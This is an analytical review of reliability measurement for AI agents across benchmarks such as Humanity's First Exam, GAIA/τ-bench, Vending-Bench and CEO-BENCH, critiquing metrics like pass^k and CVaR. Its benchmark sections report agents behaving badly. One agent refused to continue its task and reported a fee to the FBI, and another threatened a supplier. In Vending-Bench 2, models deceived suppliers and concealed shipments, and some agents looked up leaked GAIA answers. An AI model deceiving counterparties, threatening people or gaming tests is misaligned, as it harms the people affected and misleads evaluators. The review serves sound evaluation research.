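The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) can't exceed 0.25, its value when the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task. The standard deviation therefore can't exceed 2.2 points. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points is more than half that limit.

The formula can also be used to estimate how often two runs of the same task give different results, which happens with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages about 0.11, so two of its runs would disagree on about 22% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, they would disagree on about 12%. Both estimates are rough because they rest on standard deviations from ten scores.

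Bjarnason and colleagues say in their introduction that best-case and worst-case performance differ by up to 24.9 points. According to their results section, this figure is the largest improvement from one attempt to the best of five. The gap between passing at least once in five runs and passing all five is bigger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

These models are small by current standards, and many of the tasks were near the limit of what they could do. An agent might be much more consistent on tasks well within its abilities.

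### Elementary questions, six runs each

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested that possibility in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer within a minute or two. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Others involve following a simple rule, sorting a list or reading a chart. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong.

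The main measure is the chance that 16 runs in a family, four for each prompt, all pass. Kelly and colleagues estimate pass^4 for each prompt from its six runs and multiply the four results. A prompt's pass^4 is 1 if all six runs pass, 0.33 if five pass, 0.07 if four pass, and 0 if three or fewer pass. One wrong answer among a family's 24 runs therefore cuts the family's score from 1 to 0.33.

The top five models passed 96% to 98% of single runs, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 runs had to pass. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single runs and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

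It is tempting to read the drop as evidence that models give different answers to the same question. For the best model, that is mostly wrong. The published figures make it possible to split the prompts into those a model passes on all of four runs, on some of them and on none:

| Model and reasoning effort | Single runs passed | All four runs pass | Some pass | None passes | All 16 runs in a family pass |
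|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, highest | 97.3% | 95.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

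At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra passed on some runs and failed on others for only about two of the 544 prompts. It failed about 11 other prompts every time, and because these were scattered over different families, they account for nearly all of its lost score. If every run had instead carried an independent 2.2% chance of failure, only 70% of families would have gone 16 runs without one.

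Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut the share of prompts with mixed results from 7.2% to 0.4%, while the share with no passes stayed at 2.1%. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did about as well at low effort as at its highest.

GPT-6.2 Sol's mean is only half a point below Astra's, and it solved slightly more prompts at least once, but it was less consistent and scored 5.5 points lower on the family measure. The 95% confidence intervals of the two family scores overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. CVaR over pooled runs would not have shown the difference in consistency. Both models fail fewer than 5% of their runs, so their CVaRs, 0.56 for Astra and 0.46 for Sol, follow directly from their means.

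Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to prompts that a model failed on all six runs and half to prompts with mixed results. They still conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because at least one of 16 runs passes in nearly every family. A model can easily meet this weak standard by always answering three prompts in a family correctly, even if it would fail the fourth on every retry. The researchers also found that errors in perceiving images caused 73% of wrong answers, which is consistent with some failures coming from things in the images that the models can't detect.

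The exam also can't show that people are more reliable than models. Human raters were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompts kept in the final set, but they were not asked to answer repeatedly. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time.

### The effect of keeping only prompts that some model had failed

Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate original question four times on five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 runs failed. They kept a variant only if it caused at least one failure among seven models. Their questions are therefore not a random sample of easy questions.

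This filter removes every prompt that models always get right, and it is more likely to keep prompts with erratic results. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs, compared with 18% for a prompt that fails 1% of the time. The researchers later had to cut each family from five prompts to four. They dropped a variant with a known problem or, if there was none, the redundant variant with the highest pass rate.

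The failure rates are therefore much too high to apply to everyday use. For example, if the filter had discarded nine prompts for every one it kept, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed all the discarded ones, its failure rate on easy prompts in general would be 0.2% instead of 2.2%. Kelly and colleagues accept that the exam measures performance on tasks chosen to expose blind spots.

The researchers point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after prompt collection ended, so those models had no part in the initial failure filter, although outputs from the evaluated models did inform the later quality checks and the choice of which variant to drop. When testers pick prompts because a model failed them once, some of those failures were due to chance, and the same model will tend to do better the next time. The late release dates reduce this problem, but new models still face prompts that are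 hard for their predecessors, and models tend to fail the same ones. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, for a total of 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. The researchers also note that models did about equally well on originals and variants, but this is little reassurance about the filter because both had to pass through it.

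The choice of models for the filter may also have affected the ranking. Three of the seven came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a company's new models share weaknesses with its old ones, the exam tests more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took three of the top four places, but they may simply be better, and it's impossible to tell from these data how much the filter helped them.

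Errors in the answer key are another concern at this level of performance. A second model checked the failures and judged 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct. That share is small for a model that fails 30% of its runs, but it could matter more for GPT-6.2 Astra, which failed only 73 of 3,264 runs, because faulty prompts are likely to make up more of the best models' remaining failures.

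### A consistency score that only counted unanimous tasks

Agents that act over many steps have more opportunities to vary. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because those contained errors. Every agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

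They summarised these runs with a measure called outcome consistency, which should be 1 if an agent always gets the same result on a task and 0 if it passes half the time. But the formula in their preprint gave the same score to every task with mixed results. It divided the variance of the five results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. For pass/fail results with an observed success rate of p, the largest variance is p(1 − p). They calculated the variance of the results with the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio for these tasks was always 1.25, so the formula gave −0.25, which the researchers' code raised to 0.

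The preprint's score was therefore just the share of tasks with unanimous results. An agent that passed four runs out of five got the same score as one that passed two. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers explain the mistake and credit four readers with reporting it. The final version of the paper uses (2p − 1)² instead:

| Passes in five runs | Preprint score | Final score | Pairs of runs that disagree |
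|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 6 of 10 |

The corrected scores of the 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 0.625 × (1 − score), which matches the last two columns of the table. Two runs of the same task therefore gave different results 8% to 28% of the time, depending on the agent. DeepSWE-preview's estimated 22% on coding tasks is within that range.

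The new score still depends on the number of runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because a small set of runs often has mostly successes or mostly failures by chance. With one run per task, every agent would score 1. Princeton University defends the formula as a description of the runs that took place, which is fair, but scores from experiments with different numbers of runs are not comparable. The rate of disagreement between pairs of runs doesn't have this bias.

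The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from capability. An agent that fails nearly everything is very consistent. If average accuracy is a, the average of (2p − 1)² can't be lower than (2a − 1)², so an agent with an accuracy of 17% is certain to score at least 0.44. The published results follow the pattern this would produce:

| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
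|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| 44% to 71% | 8 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 28% | 2 | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |

The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest consistency. Researchers at Princeton University observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true of the order in which agents take their steps, which the researchers also measured. For results, a simpler explanation in at least some cases is that smaller models fail consistently.

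The final version also closed a loophole that could have inflated both accuracy and consistency. Some agents had access to a file containing GAIA's answers and others found copies on the web, so they could look up the correct answer on every run.

### Longer tasks

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it will complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Its chance of passing three times in a row is 74% on a ten-step task and 5% on a 100-step task. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an agent tends to keep acting on an early misunderstanding. For the same average number of mistakes, this leaves more runs without mistakes but makes the bad runs worse, a difference that a lower-tail measure can detect and a mean can't.

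In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how reliability changes with task length. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with equal numbers that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds. Of the 23,760 planned runs, 23,392 produced results.

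Task length affected scores much more in software engineering than in document processing. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit for completed parts of a task, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how risky it is for an agent. Converting a long set of documents may repeat one easy operation many times, while a long programming task can require many parts to work together. Khanal and colleagues also found that some models moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks, so a ranking from short tasks may not hold for longer ones.

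Khanal and colleagues claim that the stronger models' results became more variable on long tasks, while those of weaker models changed much less. They divide the variance of success rates on long tasks by the variance on short ones, and get at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. But this is the variance between tasks, which can rise even if a model is just as consistent on each task. Suppose a strong model always passes the same 95% of short tasks and the same 70% of long ones, and always fails the rest. The variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.21, a ratio of 4.4, though repeating a task never changes its result. A weaker model that always passes the same 40% of short tasks and 15% of long ones, and always fails the rest, has a ratio of 0.5. Khanal and colleagues call a high ratio a sign of capability, which fits this example, but the ratio doesn't measure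 how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same task.

They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, and found them in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. Their detector examines five tool calls at a time and reports a meltdown when the mix of tools suddenly becomes more varied. This will catch an agent that switches aimlessly between tools, but the 19% is a rough indication because the detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss an agent that keeps repeating the same call, which the researchers list as another symptom, because repetition makes the mix less varied. It could also mistake a legitimate change of plan for a meltdown, which may partly explain why models with more ambitious strategies had the highest rates.

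Giving agents a memory of earlier steps did not help on long tasks. For all ten models, the scaffold with added memory left the partial-credit score unchanged or lowered it.

### Severity

In SWE-bench Verified, a run that changes nothing and a run that deletes half the project both score 0. *Humanity's First Exam* likewise records a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if those runs counted as correct. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was a near miss, either off by one or with a single wrong element.

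Of the four groups, only Rabanser and colleagues grade severity. They had GPT-4o read the records of the runs and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, exposing another customer's data or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o scored each violation from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted scores up to 5.5 to a weight of 0.25, scores above 5.5 and up to 8 to 0.5, and higher scores to 1. Under its instructions, exposing personal data would normally count as 0.5 and destroying data as 1. A deleted database thus weighs four times as much as a minor violation, whereas in *First, do NOHARM* a severe harm weighs 24 times as much as a mild one.

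The overall safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average weight of a violation

where a task with several violations counts only the worst. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score separate from their overall reliability score, but it is itself an average. An agent that destroys data in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs.

CVaR at the 5% level would not distinguish those two agents either. If a run's score is minus the weight of its worst violation, both have a CVaR of −0.2, because all of each agent's violations fall within its worst 5% of runs. At the 1% level, the CVaRs are −1 and −0.25. The researchers' two components also distinguish the agents. The first breaks rules in 1% of runs with an average weight of 1, and the second in 4% of runs with an average weight of 0.25. Publishing the components is therefore more informative than publishing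 the combined score.

On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. A single language model did the grading, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Tails too fine for three to ten runs

A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence of a low failure rate. The table shows the chance that a task with a 5% failure rate passes every run, and the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record at 95% confidence.

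| Experiment | Runs per task | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Failure rate still plausible after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 | 60% | 26% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 6 | 74% | 39% |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 5 | 77% | 45% |
| Khanal and colleagues | 3 in each scaffold | 86% | 63% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra passes a prompt six times out of six, its true failure rate on that prompt could still be one in three. The full set of 3,264 runs provides much stronger evidence, but only about the average failure rate across all prompts.

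Even pooled runs can miss the rarest and most severe failures when the benchmark is small. Five runs of each of 26 airline tasks give 130 runs per model. Even if all 130 were independent, a model with a 1% chance of destroying a customer's data on each run would have a 27% chance of finishing the test without doing so.

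## Experiments with graded and open-ended scores

Graded and open-ended scores should reveal more about the lower tail than pass/fail scores, which don't record how bad a failed run was. But the largest experiment with graded or open-ended scores used pass/fail scores for most of its tasks, and the benchmarks that score agents by the money they make have only three to six runs per model.

### Instructions split over several messages

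People often give a chatbot part of a request and add the details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how much this harms the results, measuring the spread between repeated runs as well as the mean. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into "shards". In one arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and four more supply the details.

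Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one shard per message, in its own words and in whatever order suited the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had revealed every shard. For comparison, each model also received the original instruction in one message and, in a separate test, all the shards as a list.

The experiment tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models attempted 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format at temperature 1, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

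Average scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces arrived in one message, scores were 95% of their original level, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi then separated the drop into two parts. They define a model's "aptitude" on each instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its "unreliability" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They average both over the instructions. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points. They conclude that the drop involves a small loss of aptitude and a large increase in unreliability.

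The two percentages exaggerate the contrast because they have different bases. If unreliability rose by 112% to 50 points, it started at about 24 and rose by 26. A model with an aptitude of 90 would lose 14 points if its aptitude fell by 16%. Its 10th percentile, which is aptitude minus unreliability, would fall from 66 to 26. Scores would still fall most at the lower end, but the increase in unreliability would be about twice the loss of aptitude, although the ratio of the percentages is seven.

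Many bad runs seem to begin with a guess. In the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Models also tended to build on their wrong answers instead of discarding them. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the instructions that invite an early guess may also be harder. But early mistakes were hard to undo. When the simulated user restated all the instructions in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with complete instructions from the start.

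Lowering the temperature did little to reduce unreliability when instructions were split. With complete instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. With split instructions, it was still about 30 when both GPT-4o and the simulated user ran at temperature 0.

Some of the spread came from the simulated user rather than the tested model. GPT-4o-mini, tested at temperature 0, had an unreliability of 51.0 when the simulated user ran at temperature 1 and 30.5 when the user also ran at 0. The user's wording and the order of the details can change across the ten conversations about one instruction, so the tested model may not receive identical prompts. Real users vary in the same way, so this variation is reasonable to include in the test.

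### What a 10th percentile of ten runs measures

Four of the six tasks (Python, databases, software tools and maths) were really pass/fail, with scores of 0 or 100. Only the captions and summaries had graded scores. With NumPy's default interpolation, ten pass/fail runs give these results:

| Passes in ten runs | 90th percentile ("aptitude") | 10th percentile | "Unreliability" |
|---|---|---|---|
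| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A model that solves an instruction in two of ten runs gets the same aptitude and unreliability on it as a model that solves it in eight. On these tasks, aptitude is close to the share of instructions that a model solves at least twice in ten runs, and unreliability is close to the share it solves between two and eight times.

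The measures distinguish two ways a model's mean score can fall by the same amount. Laban and Hayashi give the example of a model that always solves nine instructions out of ten and never solves the other, for a mean of 90%. If its mean falls to 60% because it now always solves six and never solves the other four, its unreliability stays at 0. If the mean falls because it now solves each of the nine in only six or seven runs out of ten, its unreliability rises to 90. The experiment's results look more like the second case, so someone whose conversation has gone badly has a good chance of succeeding with a fresh start, which the researchers recommend trying. This finding doesn't show how bad the failed conversations were.

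Ten runs are also too few for a good estimate of a 10th percentile. There is a 35% chance that none of them comes from the worst tenth of the distribution. If a model solves an instruction 80% of the time, its true 10th percentile is 0 and its true unreliability is 100. But there is a 38% chance that at least nine of the ten runs pass, which would give a measured unreliability of 10 or less. Over many sets of ten runs, the measured unreliability would average 65. Averaging over 600 instructions removes much of the random error but none of this bias. The comparison between split and complete instructions is safer than either figure alone, since both formats had ten runs.

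The captions and summaries could show how severe the bad runs were, but models scored low on them even with complete instructions. GPT-4.1 averaged 54.6 on captions and 26.5 on summaries, and splitting the instructions roughly halved both scores. A summary that would normally score 26 can't lose 50 points, whereas changing from a pass to a fail on a pass/fail task lowers the score by 100. The figures of 16% and 112% cover all six tasks, so they probably reflect mostly the pass/fail tasks.

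### The best and worst of three passes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues adapted these measures to agents that diagnose software failures in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026). Many websites consist of dozens of small programs that call each other, and when one fails, errors can appear in several others. The agent receives the system's logs and performance data and has to name the component where the trouble began. The researchers collected 90 such cases from eight public datasets. A run passes if the component the agent ranks first is a true cause.

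They compared three simple ways of using a language model. The first sends the model a package of evidence and asks for an answer in a single call. The second is an agent that writes database queries until it is ready to answer. The third is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent as of 2026 (not the early model of the same name that popularised pass@k), which writes and runs its own analysis programs. All three made three passes over the cases with a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, and the two agents also made three with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

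Bi and colleagues had only three passes, so they replaced the 90th percentile with the best result and the 10th with the worst. Because the results are pass/fail, their "aptitude" is the share of cases that a system solves at least once, which is pass@3. Their "unreliability" is the share it solves in some passes but not all. Subtracting unreliability from aptitude gives pass^3, the share it solves in all three passes.

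For the two agents, moving from Luna to Sol raised aptitude by only 2 to 7 points but cut unreliability from 32–36% to 7–8%. When a case has mixed results across its three passes, two of the three possible pairs of passes give different results. Two passes therefore gave different results on 21–24% of cases with Luna and about 5% with Sol. Luna's rate of disagreement between passes is similar to the 22% estimated for DeepSWE-preview on coding tasks.

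With Luna, Codex solved 68.9% of the cases on average and the query-writing agent 68.5%, but a single pass could easily have put the two agents in the wrong order. Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% in its three passes, and the query-writing agent solved between 66% and 71%. Depending on which passes a tester compared, Codex could have scored anywhere from 9 points lower to 10 points higher than the other agent.

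On Luna, the single call never solved 26% of the cases, compared with 14% to 16% for the two agents. All three had similar unreliability. Bi and colleagues describe this as the opposite of what Laban and Hayashi found, because working over several turns improved aptitude but had little effect on reliability.

The two results don't really conflict, because the setups differed. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user held back parts of the request, so the model had to work without knowing what the user wanted. The diagnostic agents knew the whole task from the start and used their extra turns to look for evidence. They could also search all the raw data, while the single call received only evidence chosen by fixed rules, including at most 120 series of performance measurements. If the rules leave out the decisive clue, the single call will probably fail on every pass, which lowers its aptitude but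 not its reliability. The 10 or 11 points also amount to only nine or ten cases.

The unreliability figures in the two studies aren't on the same scale either. These are the averages that each measure would give for pass/fail tasks with a known success rate:

| True success rate | Best minus worst of three runs | 90th minus 10th percentile of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 98 |
| 80% | 48 | 65 |
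| 95% | 14 | 12 |

A system with an unreliability of 35 in the diagnostic study could therefore have a noticeably higher unreliability under Laban and Hayashi's method without being less consistent.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) used money as an open-ended score to test whether agents could run a small business for months. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth: cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

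Each model had five runs, and a person with no previous knowledge of the task did it once, over five hours. All the models are now obsolete, but the paper is still useful because it reports each model's worst run as well as its mean.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 0 |
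| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best mean, but its net worth rose in only three of its five runs. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the three successful runs must have averaged at least $3,370.

In Sonnet's worst run, the agent assumed that its goods had arrived when they were still on the way, and its attempts to stock the machine failed. Waiting a few hours for the delivery would have solved the problem. The agent also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the simulation. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then emailed a notice that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It then refused to continue, saying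 that the business was dead and the matter was now one for law enforcement.

The score for this run was $476, $24 less than the agent started with. Simulated time moves forward only when the agent uses its tools, so it stopped paying fees once it stopped using them. GPT-4o's lowest score was much worse, at $265.65, though it sold at least 108 items in every run. An agent that buys stock and sells some of it badly can therefore finish below one that stops almost immediately. Ranking these models by their worst run would put GPT-4o behind Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed within a few days in four of its five runs without selling anything.

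The starting balance also limits how low a score can go, because an agent with $500 can lose little more than that, while its possible gains have no limit. A company that gave an agent a credit card or the authority to sign contracts could lose far more from the same behaviour. Some harm also wouldn't appear in the accounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku acted as if a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, though the goods had arrived. It emailed him daily with ever shorter deadlines, and eventually threatened "total legal destruction" unless he paid over $30,000 within one second.

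### One human against the worst of five

The human ranks first by lowest net worth, with $844.05 against Sonnet's $476. This comparison is unfair to the models because a lowest score tends to fall as the number of runs rises. If the human's one run and the model's five runs came from identical score distributions, each of the six would be equally likely to be the worst. The human would then have the higher minimum five times in six, or 83% of the time.

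Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that the models had more opportunities for a bad result. They still expect a human's results to vary much less, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however many times they played. That is plausible, since most people would notice the mistake that ruined Sonnet's run. But it is the participant's own opinion, and variation can't be measured from a single run. A fairer test would give five people one attempt each, or compare the human with one randomly chosen run of the model. At most three of Sonnet's five runs beat the human, so a random one would have at most a 60% chance of doing so. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and lowest net worth are both $273.70, which suggests that its figures also come from a single run and may need the same allowance as the human's.

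With only five runs, the sample's CVaR is the lowest score, $476. This is the best available estimate of Sonnet's CVaR, but it is probably too high.

### Averages without the runs behind them

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the original benchmark. The agent now runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final account balance. Epoch AI notes that the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, a figure that was calculated rather than measured in a human run.

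Scores are now much higher. On the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,514.70 over five runs and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,181.87. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three models, each run six times. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

These averages don't show whether any run went as badly as Sonnet's did in 2025. The leaderboard also gives a ± figure for each model, such as ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5, which narrows the range for the worst run a little. The lowest of any five numbers is between 0.45 standard deviations below the mean, if four tie and one is better, and 1.79 below, if four tie and one is worse. If the $2,094 is a standard deviation, Opus 5's worst run made between about $7,400 and $10,200. If it is a standard error, the standard deviation is more than twice as large, and the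 worst run made between about $2,800 and $9,100. Either way, a reader would need the five balances to calculate the 5th percentile or CVaR of the runs, or to tell one disastrous run from several mediocre ones.

A high balance can also hide bad behaviour. In the six-run tests, Andon Labs found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Each of these tactics can raise the balance, so a tail measure based on money might rank a run with serious misconduct among the best.

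### Best runs and bankruptcies

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave agents a larger business to run. The agent starts a software company with $1 million and no customers, and manages its prices, advertising, research and sales for 500 simulated days. The score is the company's cash at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. Fixed rules determine almost everything that happens. The researchers criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play suppliers, because the model may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

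They tested 16 models, with three runs each. Their main results include:

| Model | Final cash in the best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
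| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

A simple program with no language model, whose settings the researchers tuned by trying many combinations, made $15.76 million.

Ranking models by their best run favors models whose results vary widely. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second on its best run, even though its companies in the other two runs failed around day 190. An agent that went bankrupt two-thirds of the time would still have a 70% chance of surviving at least one of three runs. Testing the same agent more times would also usually improve its best result.

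Ranking by the worst run gives a very different order. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, so it would rank above Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, but it lost at least 63% of its starting $1 million in every run. If a bankrupt run counts as $0, GPT-5.6 Sol's average is still about $3.8 million. An investor who could fund many such companies might choose GPT-5.6 Sol, while someone with only one company should probably choose neither it nor Qwen 3.7 Max.

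Final cash has no upper limit, but the bankruptcy rule makes its lower tail behave like a pass/fail score, because every bankrupt company ends with $0 however recklessly it was managed. Once an agent goes bankrupt in at least 5% of its runs, its 5th percentile and CVaR are both $0. The number of days survived restores some of the missing detail. Grok 4.20's companies lasted 36 days on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two failed ones lasted about 190. A tester could also let the company borrow and record its debts, which would distinguish a small loss from a ruinous one.

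Chen and colleagues plotted all three runs of every model and released the full records of what the agents did, so a reader can find the worst run and examine why it failed. The original Vending-Bench paper from Andon Labs plotted individual runs for only two models. The summary table from Chen and colleagues gives final cash only for the best run, so the table alone isn't enough to calculate the mean or the minimum for a model that stayed solvent.

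Those records still cover only three attempts, too few for Qwen 3.7 Max's clean record to be much reassurance. All the runs also used one version of the simulated market, with the same random seed. The seed fixes some of the market's chance events, such as the order in which market research uncovers new groups of customers. Using the same seed makes the comparison between models fairer, but the results therefore don't show how an agent would cope with worse luck.

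## Studies that rank systems by CVaR

The business simulations ran each model only three to six times, too few to estimate a 5% tail. Several other studies rank systems by CVaR or a closely related measure, and most of them have hundreds or thousands of scores. They usually get this many by testing each system on many different inputs, so the worst 5% of scores may come from difficult inputs. In that case, a user can learn little from them about how much the result would change if the system tried the same input again.

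### Training runs and rollouts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Two training runs with identical settings can produce agents of very different quality. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues at Google, 2019) proposed using CVaR to measure the risk of a poor run.

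Chan and colleagues computed CVaR over two sets of scores. The first is the final performance of many separate training runs. The second is the performance of a fixed policy (the rule for choosing actions that training produces) over many rollouts, which are single attempts at the task after training has stopped. CVaR across rollouts more closely matches repeated runs of a language model, because a company trains a model once and its customers then use it many times. Chan and colleagues also applied CVaR to drops in performance during training, measured both from one evaluation to the next and from the highest level reached so far.

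"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" tested five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each algorithm had 30 training runs per task, and each resulting policy had 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. The paper also analysed existing data on four variants of the DQN algorithm, each trained five times on each of 60 Atari games. At a 5% tail level, CVaR across five training runs is just the worst run's result.

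Scores on different tasks aren't comparable, so Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. They computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resampled the runs 1,000 times. To check whether two algorithms differed, they used a permutation test, which pools the runs of both algorithms, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the difference in average rank, repeating this at least 1,000 times. If the algorithms were equivalent, their labels would be arbitrary, and the actual difference would be similar to those from the random splits. The test suits a tail measure because it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The researchers also corrected for the number of pairs they compared.

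The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. On the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had the highest medians, which were about equal. SAC beat TD3 on every reliability measure during training, but both did relatively poorly on every measure after training, including CVaR across rollouts. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

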